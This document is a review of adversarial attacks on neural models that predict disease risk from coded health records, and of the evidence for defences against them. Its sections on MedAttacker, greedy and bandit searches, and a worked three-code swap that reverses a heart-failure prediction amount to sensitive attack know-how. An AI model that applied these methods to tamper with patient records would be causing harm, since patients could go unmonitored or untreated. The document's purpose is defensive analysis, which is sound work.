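# Defending electronic health record models against adversarial changes to medical codes and visits

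## Health record models and how their inputs can be manipulated

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital record of a patient's diagnoses, procedures, drugs, test results and notes. Hospitals and insurers keep these records for treatment and billing. Researchers have also trained neural networks on them to predict whether a patient will develop heart failure, return to hospital or die. These networks, called clinical sequence models, process a patient's past visits in chronological order and output a prediction, usually a risk score between 0 and 1.

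Like other neural networks, health record models can give a different answer after a very small change to the input. In a health record, this can mean altering a few of the medical codes that stand for diagnoses, procedures and drugs. An attacker who does so may make the model rate a high-risk patient as low-risk, even though the patient's condition hasn't changed. Suitable defences depend on how the model processes a record and which parts of the record an attacker can access.

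### From patient to model input

Claims data is the part of the health record that providers send to insurers for payment. *Interpretable Representation Learning for Healthcare via Capturing Disease Progression through Time* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient in such data as a sequence of visits, each with an admission day and an unordered set of codes. Diagnosis codes come from a fixed dictionary, ICD-9 or its successor ICD-10 (the International Classification of Diseases), and procedure codes often come from another, CPT (Current Procedural Terminology). The time between visits varies a great deal, and a patient may go a long time without a visit and then have several in quick succession.

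A neural network takes numbers as input, so each visit becomes a list of zeros and ones, with one position for every code in the vocabulary. A one means that the code was recorded at that visit. The lists are long and mostly zeros. *MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) ran attack experiments on heart-failure data with 8,692 diagnosis codes, about 39 visits per patient and about four codes per visit, so a typical visit's list has about four ones and 8,688 zeros.

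The network's first layer then maps each code to an embedding, a short vector of learned numbers, and commonly represents the visit as the sum of its codes' embeddings. The sum does not depend on order, which suits an unordered set. Because the embeddings are added, swapping one code for another shifts the visit's representation by exactly the difference between their embeddings. If training placed two clinically similar codes far apart, a swap that looks trivial to a doctor changes the representation by a large amount.

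Some developers first reduce the number of distinct codes. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) grouped about 14,000 ICD-9 diagnosis codes into 283 categories using the standard Clinical Classifications Software (CCS). The model's input then shows that a patient had, say, some alcohol-related disorder, but not which one.

Medical codes record what someone documented, which is not quite the same as what happened in the patient's body. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of models that simulate patients, warns that the recorded future "is not purely biological". This helps attackers because the model has learned from records, which can be changed without any change in the patient.

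### The main model designs

RETAIN, the model that Choi and colleagues built, is a recurrent network with attention. A recurrent network goes through the visits one at a time and carries a running summary from each to the next. Attention is a set of weights, computed afresh for each patient, that fix how much each part of the input counts. RETAIN runs two recurrent networks over the visits, from the latest back to the earliest. One produces a single weight for each visit, the other a weight for each coordinate of that visit's embedding. The model multiplies the embeddings by both, adds up the results over all visits and turns the total into a risk score. Because these last steps are simple, a user can work out how much each code contributed. On data with 3,884 heart-failure cases and 28,903 controls, RETAIN reached an AUC of 0.87, against 0.79 for logistic regression on code counts. (AUC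 is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who developed the disease above a random patient who did not.)

Song, Rajan and colleagues (2017), in *Attend and Diagnose*, replaced recurrence with a Transformer, the architecture that also underlies large language models. For each time step, their model, SAnD, computes a weighted average over the earlier steps in a fixed window, using eight sets of weights in parallel. Averaging ignores order, so SAnD adds to each step a vector that marks its position. At the end, it compresses the sequence into a fixed number of slots that preserve rough order. It can process all steps at once, whereas a recurrent network must finish one visit before starting the next. Song and colleagues built SAnD for intensive-care measurements, with 76 numbers per time step, not for medical codes. Ye and colleagues adapted it to codes, and their results concern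 that adapted version.

Time-aware models use the dates of visits. The basic form of RETAIN does not use the number of days between visits, and adding the dates raised its AUC by only 0.003. Bai and colleagues gave each code two learned numbers, an initial influence θ and a rate of change μ. Their model weights a code by S(θ − μΔt), where Δt is the time between the visit and the prediction, and S maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A chronic disease can then keep its influence for years while the influence of a cured infection fades. *HiTANet* (2020) introduced a model of the same name that uses time at two stages. A Transformer that takes in the visit times gives each visit a local weight, a further attention step weights the time steps globally, and the model combines the two sets of weights. Because HiTANet also contains a Transformer, it is hard to sort these models neatly by architecture.

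The newest designs, generative EHR foundation models, learn to continue a patient's record event by event, as a language model continues a text. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) includes Foresight, ETHOS, CoMET and Delphi-2M in this group. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained CoMET on 115 billion events from 118 million patients. The data came from a database that pools records from health systems using software from Epic, a large American EHR vendor. CoMET reads tokens from a vocabulary of 7,105 rather than zeros and ones. An ICD-10 code becomes one to three tokens, the first for the broad category and any others for detail. Other tokens mark the start and end of an encounter and the passage of time. Diagnoses from the same day are put in random order because the database records their date but not their time.

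Comet estimates a patient's risk by simulating many futures and counting how many contain the event. Suppose it simulates 60 futures to estimate the two-year risk of stroke. Ten contain a stroke within two years, 40 run the full two years without one, and 10 end early without one. Comet excludes the last 10, so the estimated risk is 10 in 50, or 20%. Across 78 tasks, Comet generally matched or beat models trained for a single task, though not for patients being treated for high cholesterol. Because the score comes from sampling, it varies between runs, so an attacker comparing two versions of a record needs more queries to tell a real effect from noise.

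Pang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CEHR-XGPT*, used a separate token for each number of days between visits, up to 1,080, and trained one model to predict outcomes, summarise patients and generate synthetic records. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) presents a simulator whose event frequencies have a correlation above 0.98 with the real ones. That figure describes averages over genuine records, so it is not evidence of how the simulator behaves on a record that somebody has tampered with.

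These models are close to clinical use. Epic now calls Comet "Curiosity" and plans to evaluate it case by case before it is used in daily work. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), twenty healthcare organisations are working to validate it, and Epic plans to release it inside its EHR software in March 2027. Ye and colleagues attacked three older models, RETAIN, SAnD and HiTANet, and it is unclear how far their results apply to Curiosity.

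### What counts as an attack

A patient's record can be written as V = [v₁, v₂, …, v_T], where v_t is the set of codes at visit t. A model F turns V into a score and predicts label 1 (the patient will develop the disease) if the score exceeds a threshold δ, and 0 otherwise. Ye and colleagues define an adversarial example as a record V′ that the model misclassifies, although it differs in only a few codes from a record V that the model classifies correctly. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest number of codes the attacker may change. In their main experiments, Ye and colleagues set ε to 5 and let the attacker change codes in at most 20 of a patient's visits, about half the average record.

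The definition covers only replacing one code with another, but an attacker could also delete or add a code. Adding an empty code, ∅, to the dictionary extends the definition to these cases. Deleting code 496 is then the substitution 496 → ∅, and adding it is ∅ → 496. Each uses one unit of the budget. In the vector of zeros and ones, however, a deletion or an addition flips one position while a swap flips two, so a budget of five swaps can change ten positions. Anyone who compares budgets across studies has to check whether the researchers counted substitutions or flipped positions.

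Choi and colleagues give a non-adversarial example of how adding entries to a health record can change a model's prediction. To show that RETAIN takes treatment into account, they added two kinds of medication for irregular heartbeat to one patient's record, and the predicted risk of heart failure fell from 0.247 to 0.217.

Ye and colleagues tested a narrower attack than the one they defined. For each code, they randomly picked at most ten possible substitutes from the same CCS category, a restriction meant to keep the altered record plausible. The substitutes include no empty code, so the attack can only replace one code with another. *SurvAttack* (2024), an attack on models that estimate the time until an event, considers three possible actions on each code. To keep its changes clinically realistic, it uses medical ontologies and statistics on which codes occur together. The definition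 of Ye and colleagues keeps dates fixed, so it excludes forged visit dates, even though time-aware models use dates as input.

An attacker's options also depend on how much of the model they can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate directly which codes move the score most. *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019), an early attack on coded histories, combines this calculation with the model's attention weights to pick the codes. Against attention-based models, the attack cut the area under the precision-recall curve, an accuracy measure suited to rare outcomes, from 0.5 to 0.08.

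In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and has to probe it. Ye and colleagues consider this the realistic case, since companies train models on private data and offer the predictions as a cloud service. Their attack, MedAttacker, removes codes one at a time and measures how the score changes. It also cuts the record off after successive visits to measure what each visit added. These measurements set the initial probabilities for choosing which positions to change, and reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) then improves them. At each chosen position, the attack tries every code in the substitute set and keeps the one that changes the score most. Some search of this kind is unavoidable because twenty visits with four codes each, and ten substitutes per code, allow more than two trillion different five-code changes. MedAttacker also needs the numerical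 score and would not work with only a yes-or-no output.

The manipulations described so far happen at prediction time, when an attacker alters a record before a trained model processes it. Data poisoning alters the records used to train the model. This changes the model's parameters, so it can affect predictions for patients whose own records were not altered. A single forged entry may do both. For example, the final round of training for the simulator in *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* used only records from 2022, to fit recent practice. A code falsified in such a year would immediately distort the patient's own prediction and might later distort the model.

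### Three codes in a heart-failure record

Ye and colleagues describe one patient from their heart-failure data. The record shows six visits with 23 diagnosis codes, including chest pain, pneumonia, tobacco use and high blood pressure. HiTANet gave the patient a score of 0.70 and correctly predicted heart failure. MedAttacker then made three swaps.

| Visit | Original code | Replacement | What the two share |
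|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 305.00, alcohol abuse | 303.93, alcohol dependence in remission | alcohol-related disorders |
| 5 | 724.2, lumbago (low back pain) | 723.8, cervical syndrome (neck) | spondylosis and other back problems |
| 5 | 496, chronic airway obstruction | 491.8, other chronic bronchitis | chronic obstructive lung disease |

The score fell to 0.33, and HiTANet now predicted no heart failure.

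Each swap is easy to overlook on its own. A coder might well hesitate between 496 and 491.8, for example. The changes look odder when the visits are read together. Visit 2 now shows alcohol dependence in remission, while visits 3 and 4 still show alcohol abuse because the attack did not change those visits. The pain in visit 5 has moved from the lower back to the neck, which is a different complaint in the same category. Ye and colleagues hold that the altered record still looks reasonable to humans, but they base this on the shared categories, not on a test with coders or clinicians. They also call the three original codes closely related to heart failure, which is hard to believe of low back pain. Perhaps the model had learned a chance association from its training data, and the attack exploited it.

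All three swaps would have no effect on a model that reads CCS categories instead of individual codes, as RETAIN originally did, because both versions of the record would produce identical vectors and identical scores. The attack's success therefore depends heavily on whether the model's input format distinguishes the original codes from their substitutes. Grouping codes is not a complete defence, because an attacker can still swap codes across categories. Grouping also discards detail that may be useful for prediction. This example covers only one patient; the attack against HiTANet succeeded on 23% of all heart-failure test records.

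### Who could gain

Those who might benefit from manipulating a score have different aims, though the examples here are possible motives, not documented cases. A patient applying for insurance would want a low score, but might prefer a high one if it gave access to a monitoring programme or an expensive treatment. An insurer could use a low score to refuse authorisation for preventive care, but would want high scores wherever its income rises with its members' recorded illness.

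Hospitals face pressure to push predicted risk both up and down. Fierce Healthcare quotes Eddie Qureshi, who runs the reimbursement company Rainfall Health, on US federal payments tied to 30-, 60- and 90-day care episodes and on readmission penalties. If a payer compared a hospital's results with predicted risk, the hospital would gain if patients looked sicker on arrival than they were. If a low readmission score justified an early discharge, it would gain if they looked healthier. An outsider who breaks into the system might want to harm one patient, extort money or discredit the model.

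The heart-failure patient above is worse off in most of these scenarios, because a score of 0.33 may mean that nobody follows up. Only the outsider has to break in. Hospital staff write codes as part of their job, so a defence that only blocks outsiders would not stop them.

### The candidate defences

The defences fall into seven families, and the evidence behind them differs in kind.

- Choice of model: attack experiments on coded records, which compare a few architectures.
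- Limits on access: the same sort of experiment, with more or fewer visits open to the attacker.
- Detectors that flag suspicious inputs: laboratory tests, some of them on other data such as vital signs or network logs.
- Cross-checks against notes, test results and coding rules: studies of coding accuracy, mostly without a deliberate attacker.
- Adversarial training, in which the model learns from manipulated examples: training experiments, partly on text and vital signs.
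- Certified robustness, a guarantee that no change within the budget alters a prediction: mathematical proof, with trials largely on other kinds of data.
- Record-keeping controls, such as logs of who changed what: experience from health systems in use.

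## Why coded health records are harder to defend than images

Researchers first found adversarial examples in image models and developed most defences on them, so images are the natural comparison, though even their defences are limited. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers, using results from one standard set of attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, which is barely visible. The most robust model classifies 93.6% of untouched pictures correctly, but only 75.28% under attack (its robust accuracy). On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the attacker may shift values by half as much, and the most robust model scores 78.80% on untouched pictures and 62.12% under attack. The best ordinary models reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet when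 pictures are untouched, so the robust models are less accurate even without an attack. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024.

Rewriting a few pixels completely is closer to changing a few codes. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports a model for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, that correctly classifies 63.8% of unaltered pictures and 55.3% when an attacker can change any ten of the 1,024 pixels to any colour. The best image defences leave between a quarter and almost half of the pictures misclassified. Defending coded records involves the same problems and several others.

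### A code cannot change by a little

The usual attack on an image model uses the gradient, which measures how fast the model's error grows as each pixel value rises. The attacker moves all the values a tiny step in the direction that increases the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats, and every intermediate result is still an image. Adversarial training depends on this procedure because it requires new adversarial examples throughout training, and gradient steps produce them with little computation.

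In a coded visit, the gradient might indicate that the risk score would fall if code 496 went from 1 to 0.97, but no such visit exists because a code is either present (1) or absent (0). Rounding 0.97 back to 1 undoes the step, and going all the way to 0 is a jump well outside the range where the gradient is reliable. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured this problem in images, where replacing a whole pixel raises the same difficulty. The predicted effect of the replacement can be wrong by up to λC/2, where C is the number of colour channels and λ limits how fast the gradient itself changes. This error would shrink towards zero with tiny steps, but replacing a whole pixel is a large step. On nine CIFAR-10 models from a public leaderboard of robust models, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five ImageNet models it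 was between −0.21 and 0.04, so the predicted size of the effect was close to useless.

An attacker can use the gradient as a hint and check each candidate change on the model itself. This checking is a greater burden for a defender, because adversarial training would have to repeat it for every record in every round. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2023) replaces the discrete search with a continuous problem that gradient methods can solve.

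### No agreed measure of closeness

A defence has to specify which changes it covers. For images, researchers usually include every image within some numerical distance of the original. Orsini, Bao and colleagues (2022) point out in *AdvCat*, a study of network logs and news articles, that this approach fails for categories, which have no order. ICD-9 codes look like numbers on a scale, but 250.00 is type 2 diabetes and 250.01 is type 1. Code 820.8 is a closed fracture of the neck of the femur, and 820.9 is an open one.

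The perturbation budget counts changed codes, which avoids the false scale but treats every change as equally large. *SurvAttack* criticises this as simplistic because codes carry different amounts of information. It instead passes the original and altered records through a neural network trained on a medical ontology and patient histories, then compares the two resulting vectors. That probably tracks clinical meaning better than a count, but the measure of closeness now depends on a second neural network, which may have weaknesses of its own.

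The word "imperceptible" is also hard to apply to health records. A person looking at an altered image cannot see the change, but anyone who opens a health record can read the code 303.93, so the test is whether the code arouses suspicion. Research on tabular data has tried to define this. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) proposes a set of properties, including numerical proximity to the original. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) emphasizes statistical consistency and finds that a standard gradient attack produces rows that visibly differ from the rest of the dataset. In patient records, however, a statistical criterion would flag a genuine rare disease and accept a forged diagnosis of a common one.

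Wenjie Wang (2022), in *Towards the Robustness of Deep Learning Systems Against Adversarial Examples*, argues that changes to sequential data are easier to notice than changes to images, and gives grammar mistakes and large changes in vital signs as examples. This should help the defender, but not much against a swap between two neighbouring codes, which leaves a record as well-formed as before.

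Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that a perfect distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Under a perfect distance, inputs with the same true label would always be closer to each other than to inputs with a different label. A developer who had one could label any new input correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour, and so would no longer need the model.

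### A changed code can change the right answer

Nearly all defences assume that the correct answer stays the same for every change within the budget. This is a safe assumption for images when the budget is small. Tramèr and colleagues used handwritten digits to study what happens when it fails. They changed 20 pixels of a 3 so that people read it as a 5, but overly robust models still answered 3. Another model was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images when each pixel shifted by up to 0.4 (on a scale from 0 to 1). The researchers altered images within that limit so that people read them as a different digit. The model agreed with people on 60% of the images altered automatically and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed the original answer even when the correct answer had changed.

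The problem differs slightly in health records because the true label describes the patient rather than the record. If a forger changes a patient's code from type 2 diabetes to type 1, the patient's future stays the same, so the model should ignore the change. But another patient with an otherwise identical history may really have type 1 diabetes, and the model should use the code for that patient. The model receives identical records in both cases, so any robustness to the swap makes it less accurate for patients whose code is correct.

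How much this matters depends on the budget. The heart-failure patient described earlier had 23 codes, so a budget of five covers more than a fifth of the history. An attacker could delete both pneumonia diagnoses, the bronchitis and the chronic airway obstruction, and still have one change left. A model provably robust to five deletions would have to make the same prediction with or without those four lung diagnoses.

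### Gaps, mistakes and scarce data

A deleted code is harder to spot than a missing patch in an image, because an image has a value at every pixel, while most visits list only a few codes and patients visit irregularly. A missing diagnosis may mean that the patient was healthy, did not seek care or saw a doctor who did not record it. This sparsity also hampers defences that add random noise to the input, since adding noise to a list of mostly zeros mainly adds false diagnoses.

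Records also contain honest mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that one code in fifty is wrong. An average record of 164 codes would then contain about three errors, as many as the swaps that reversed the heart-failure patient's prediction. A detector that flagged every record with at least three wrong codes would flag more than half of all patients. Honest mistakes do much less harm than deliberately chosen changes. Ye and colleagues' attack reversed 23% of HiTANet's heart-failure predictions, while random swaps within the same limits reversed only 1.6%. Tampering differs from honest error in which codes change, so a detector that only counts unusual codes will miss it.

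Finally, patient records are confidential, so few coded datasets are public. Anyone can download CIFAR-10 and run the standard attacks on a new defence, which is how Bunzel could compare 186 models. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, used insurance claims that a health technology company had collected. The two attack studies discussed below use the same set of 7,314 patients, and the earlier one set aside 500 patients for its attacks. With so little shared data, it is hard to know whether a result reflects health records in general or the coding habits behind one dataset.

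### How many altered records there are

In Ye and colleagues' heart-failure data, patients average 38.74 visits and 4.24 codes per visit, or about 164 codes per record. There are about 930 million ways to choose five of those codes. If each chosen code has ten possible substitutes, each choice allows 100,000 combinations, so there are about 93 trillion ways to replace exactly five codes in one patient's record. At a thousand predictions per second, scoring all the altered records would take roughly 2,900 years.

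The total depends heavily on how many substitutes each code is allowed. If any of the 8,692 codes could replace any other, the total would rise to about 5 × 10²⁸.

An attacker can use a greedy search instead of scoring them all. The search tries all 1,640 single swaps, keeps the one that moves the score most, then tries the 1,630 swaps at the remaining positions, and so on. After five rounds it has scored 8,100 versions, which takes about eight seconds at the same speed. It can miss the best set of five swaps, because that set may not include the best first swap.

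*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses a simple model of an image to show how checking each change reduces the number of steps an attacker needs. The image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of which help the attacker. The attacker changes 20 pixels at a time, and at least ten of them must be helpful. If the gradient contains no information and the attacker accepts every step, at most one step in about 70 million succeeds. If the attacker instead swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only the swaps that improve the result, about 300 steps are enough.

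### Why greedy search comes close to the best attack

Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, explain when a greedy search is reliable. Finding the best set of changes is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Greedy search does not guarantee the best set, and the quality of its result depends on whether the changes have diminishing returns.

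Let g(S) be the highest score for the wrong answer that an attacker can reach using some or all of the changes in a set S. The function is submodular if a further change never helps more when the attacker has already made others. Real models seldom satisfy this exactly, so Wang and colleagues use a weaker condition, measured by the submodularity ratio γ. Take any set S and any group of further changes A. Add up what each change in A would gain on its own, and divide by what they gain together:

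γ = min over S and A of Σ [g(S ∪ {a}) − g(S)] / [g(S ∪ A) − g(S)]

The sum runs over the changes a in A. The function g is submodular if γ is at least 1 and only weakly submodular if γ is lower. Suppose that deleting either of two lung diagnoses raises the wrong score by 0.05, because the model can still use the other, while deleting both raises it by 0.20. The ratio is then 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. Greedy search may overlook such a pair because neither deletion alone raises the score much.

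Greedy search reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) times the best possible value. This minimum is 63% for γ = 1, 39% for γ = 0.5, and just under 10% for γ = 0.1, though the search may do far better in practice.

Wang and colleagues then tie γ to the shape of the model. They call a model f regular if its output stays near the straight-line prediction that its gradient gives. For any two inputs x and y within the budget, the condition is:

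−(M/2)‖y − x‖² ≤ f(y) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·(y − x) ≤ −(m/2)‖y − x‖²

A small M means that the model is smooth, and a large m means that its output curves downwards, so that each successive change adds less. The guaranteed value of γ rises as M falls and m rises, so a smoother model is easier to search. The theorem only compares greedy search with the best attack and doesn't establish how strong the best attack is, so it doesn't show that smoothness is bad for security. A very smooth model might have no successful attack within the budget, in which case even a perfect search would find nothing.

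To test the theory on health data, Wang and colleagues trained three recurrent networks to predict heart failure from 4,130 diagnosis codes. The first was a standard network. In the second, they forced all parameters to be positive, which makes g submodular. In the third, they replaced every parameter below −1 with a random positive number, which makes the model less smooth. The attacker could add or remove any code at any visit.

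| Model | Accuracy | Success of greedy search over a few random candidates | Average changes, gradient-guided search | Average changes, full greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.2% | 10–25% | 1.8–2.1 | 1.0 |
| Positive parameters | 93.0% | 44–48% | 1.4–1.6 | 1.0 |
| Randomised parameters | 92.8% | 6–9% | 3.0–3.1 | 1.0 |

The ranges cover different numbers of candidates per round. The gradient-guided search, which tries only the changes with the largest gradients, succeeded on at least 98% of records. As the theory predicts, the most regular model was the easiest to attack, although it was about as accurate as the others. Yet full greedy search broke all three models on every record with a single change. It had up to an hour per record, while the other searches had a minute.

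Wang and colleagues left rules for plausible changes to later work, so the one change in that last result could be adding a serious heart diagnosis to a record with no related history. The result shows how strongly these models react to individual codes, but a clinician might well notice such an edit.

### Searching with a bandit algorithm

The full greedy search in this study is more thorough than the simple version, which takes 8,100 trials. In every round, it combines each candidate with every subset of the changes already made, so the number of trials roughly doubles each round. For 164 codes with ten substitutes each, five rounds take about 50,000 trials. Bao, Han and colleagues (2022) designed a faster method called FEAT in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*.

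FEAT treats the attack as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name refers to a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide coins between machines that have paid well and machines that have hardly been tried. In FEAT, each machine is an entry in the record that the attacker could modify, and the payout is the model's score for the wrong answer minus its score for the right one.

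The search begins by ranking all entries by the size of their gradients and keeping the top few. It tries each of these once. It then repeatedly picks the entry with the highest value of

average payout + √(α · v · log t / n) + (log t) / n

where v is the variance of that entry's payouts, n is how often the search has picked it, t is the number of rounds so far, and α sets how adventurous the search is. An entry can score highly because it has paid well or because the search has hardly tried it. After a number of rounds equal to a third of the budget, FEAT recalculates the gradients and starts again from the altered record. The cost grows in proportion to the number of these restarts and does not double.

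Bao and colleagues also prove that the regret, meaning the payout lost by not always choosing the best entry, grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. The proof assumes that payouts stay stable, but each change to the record shifts the payouts of the other entries. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments showing that the shift is small over a few rounds. With a budget of six, each restart lasts only two rounds, so a bound on long-run growth is little help in judging the attack in practice.

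The experiments are more convincing. On the same 7,314-patient dataset, with up to six changes allowed per record, FEAT succeeded on 94% of records, averaging 20 model queries and 0.35 seconds per record. Full greedy search succeeded on 84% and needed 58,000 queries and 482 seconds. Greedy search had a lower success rate than in the earlier study, probably because of the 1,000-second time limit used here.

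### Does the difficulty protect the model?

The NP-hardness of finding the best attack is weak evidence that attackers will fail. It concerns the exact optimum in the worst case, while an attacker needs just one altered record on the wrong side of the threshold. It also applies to budgets that can grow with the record. If the budget is fixed at five changes, trying every version takes polynomial time. The number of versions is still huge, but greedy search avoids trying them all.

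Defending a record is harder than attacking it. To rule out an attack on one patient's record, a proof must cover all 93 trillion versions, and the next patient needs a new proof. According to Bao, Han and colleagues in *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data*, certifying such a model is NP-hard, so the defender, like the attacker, has to approximate. An approximate attack can still succeed, but an approximate proof has to be conservative, so it will fail to certify some records that are safe.

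Testing a model by attacking it can also mislead. The quick random search made the network with randomised parameters fail on fewer than one record in ten, while the slower search defeated it every time. A developer who tried only the quick search might have called the network robust.

Limiting what attackers can see and change protects models better. FEAT needs the model's gradients. Bao and colleagues also ran a version without them, which reached the same 94% but needed 7,108 queries per record instead of 20, and a hospital could notice thousands of queries about near-identical patients. Restricting the changes may matter even more. Under the tighter limits that Ye and colleagues set, their attack succeeded on no more than 27% of records for any model and disease. Their models, data and attacker's access all differed from those in the other two studies, so the lower rate cannot be attributed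 to the restriction alone. Like MedAttacker, FEAT relies on numerical scores, and Bao and colleagues leave open how well an attacker would do against a model that gives only yes or no.

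## What attack experiments show about model choice and limits on access

In the longer version of their study, Ye and colleagues advise defenders to build risk models from Transformers and to restrict access to patient records. They base both recommendations on how often MedAttacker succeeded against ordinary models. They did not train any model to resist attack or put a defence in front of one, so their results only show which undefended models MedAttacker defeated least often.

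### Three models and three diseases

The data are insurance claims for heart failure, kidney disease and dementia. Each dataset has three patients without the disease for every patient who developed it. The attacks ran on 1,848 records for heart failure, 1,686 for kidney disease and 1,431 for dementia. The main comparison allows at most five changes within 20 visits.

MedAttacker first measures how much each visit and each code matters. Visit t gets the contribution score

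ξ_t = F([v₁, …, v_t]) − F([v₁, …, v_{t−1}]),

so if adding visit 5 takes the risk score from 0.40 to 0.55, its contribution is 0.15. These numbers, rescaled to sum to one, become the starting probabilities for picking a visit and then a code within it.

The attack then makes repeated attempts, each using the whole budget. The reward is the size of each change in the risk score. Choices that led to large rewards become more likely in the next attempt, so the attack can recover from a poor first guess that a greedy search would be stuck with.

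For comparison, Ye and colleagues ran random swaps and five attacks from research on text, treating each visit as a sentence and each code as a word. The strongest of these was PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), which ranks positions by how much each code matters and how much its best substitute would change the score. The table gives the share of test records whose prediction each attack reversed.

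| Disease | Attack | HiTANet | RETAIN | SAnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | Random swaps | 1.62% | 0.97% | 0.38% |
| Heart failure | PWWS | 19.97% | 8.77% | 2.81% |
| Heart failure | MedAttacker | 23.05% | 8.98% | 3.46% |
| Kidney disease | Random swaps | 1.25% | 0.59% | 1.90% |
| Kidney disease | PWWS | 19.69% | 9.13% | 14.18% |
| Kidney disease | MedAttacker | 21.89% | 8.84% | 12.93% |
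| Dementia | Random swaps | 1.68% | 1.26% | 0.70% |
| Dementia | PWWS | 25.09% | 14.26% | 5.38% |
| Dementia | MedAttacker | 26.83% | 14.68% | 4.40% |

MedAttacker was the strongest attack in six of the nine combinations of model and disease. PWWS beat it in the other three, two of which involve SAnD. A defender should therefore judge a model by the strongest attack on it for each disease, because a real attacker can try several.

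### What the percentages leave out

Ye and colleagues calculate the attack success rate by dividing the number of correct predictions the attack reversed by all test records, including those the model got wrong before the attack. The rate is therefore the accuracy the model loses, in percentage points, and it is lower than the share of correct predictions reversed. For example, if HiTANet had been right about 85% of the heart-failure patients, the 426 reversals would be 27% of its correct predictions, compared with 23% of all heart-failure records.

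The study does not report how accurate the models were before the attack, which is a serious gap. A model that answered "no heart failure" for everyone would be right about roughly three quarters of these patients, and it would appear more robust than every model in the table because no change of codes could reverse its answer. A milder version of this fault, making little use of the codes, could partly explain SAnD's low figures. The choice of denominator cannot explain them, though, because MedAttacker reversed 64 of SAnD's heart-failure predictions and 166 of RETAIN's. The two rates would be equal only if SAnD had been right about 39% as many patients as RETAIN.

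The results also combine two kinds of error. An attack counts as successful whether it makes the model miss a sick patient or flag a healthy one, although a miss can leave the patient untreated.

### Is a Transformer safer?

The case for Transformers rests on heart failure and dementia, where MedAttacker succeeded less often against SAnD (3.46% and 4.40%) than against RETAIN (8.98% and 14.68%). Ye and colleagues' recommendation leaves out kidney disease, where MedAttacker succeeded more often against SAnD (12.93%) than against RETAIN (8.84%). That difference, 69 of 1,686 patients, is too large to attribute to which patients happened to be in the test set. Even random swaps reversed 32 of SAnD's kidney disease predictions and only 10 of RETAIN's, so the SAnD model for that disease was evidently unstable in general, not just vulnerable to MedAttacker.

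HiTANet is an even bigger problem for the recommendation because it also contains a Transformer and was the easiest model to attack for all three diseases. Its use of visit times may be the cause, but MedAttacker never changes a date, so the weakness would have to lie in how HiTANet weights the visits. The three models differ in too many ways to settle this. A fair test would replace the recurrent part of one model with a Transformer, change nothing else, and train each version several times. Ye and colleagues report one figure per model and disease, so it's unclear how much retraining would change the models' ranking.

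Their explanation is that a recurrent network passes errors along from visit to visit, while a Transformer processes all visits in parallel. This is plausible, but they did not measure whether errors build up this way, and the work they cite for it is about animating computer characters. RETAIN is also an odd example of the problem, because its recurrent networks only set the attention weights, and each code's embedding goes directly into the final sum.

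Experiments on other kinds of data don't show a consistent advantage for Transformers either. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on healthcare AI, cites work in which Transformers withstood altered pathology images better than convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the lens of Adversary* (2020) concluded that, on sound recordings, convolution seemed more robust than either recurrence or the self-attention used in Transformers. Under the same amount of noise, mean average precision fell from 0.352 to 0.214 for a purely convolutional network and from 0.356 to 0.183 for one with a recurrent layer. The researchers also suspected that the convolutional network merely hid its gradients from the attack, in which case a different attack might have broken it.

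The choice of model hardly mattered for credit-card applications. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports attack success rates between 95.7% and 100% against models ranging from a single decision tree to Transformers. On medical codes, *SurvAttack* also badly degraded all four survival models it targeted.

Ye and colleagues draw too broad a conclusion. Models do differ in their vulnerability to attack, sometimes by a factor of six on the same records. A hospital choosing between two models should therefore attack both on its own data and for the disease in question, because knowing that a model is a Transformer is a poor substitute for that test.

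### Limiting which visits an attacker can change

Ye and colleagues measured the effect of access only for HiTANet's heart failure predictions. With 5 changes allowed, the attack success rate rose from 23.05% to 31.33% when the number of accessible visits went from 20 to 40. With 20 visits accessible, it rose from 23.05% to 30.52% when the number of allowed changes went from 5 to 15.

The average record has slightly fewer than forty visits, so the first comparison is roughly between a half-closed record and an open one. Closing half the visits protected about 153 of the 1,848 patients but left around 426 exposed, so it stopped about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Tripling the budget likewise raised the success rate by only about a third. This is probably because a few codes decide most of the vulnerable predictions and the attacker often finds enough of them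 in whichever half stays open.

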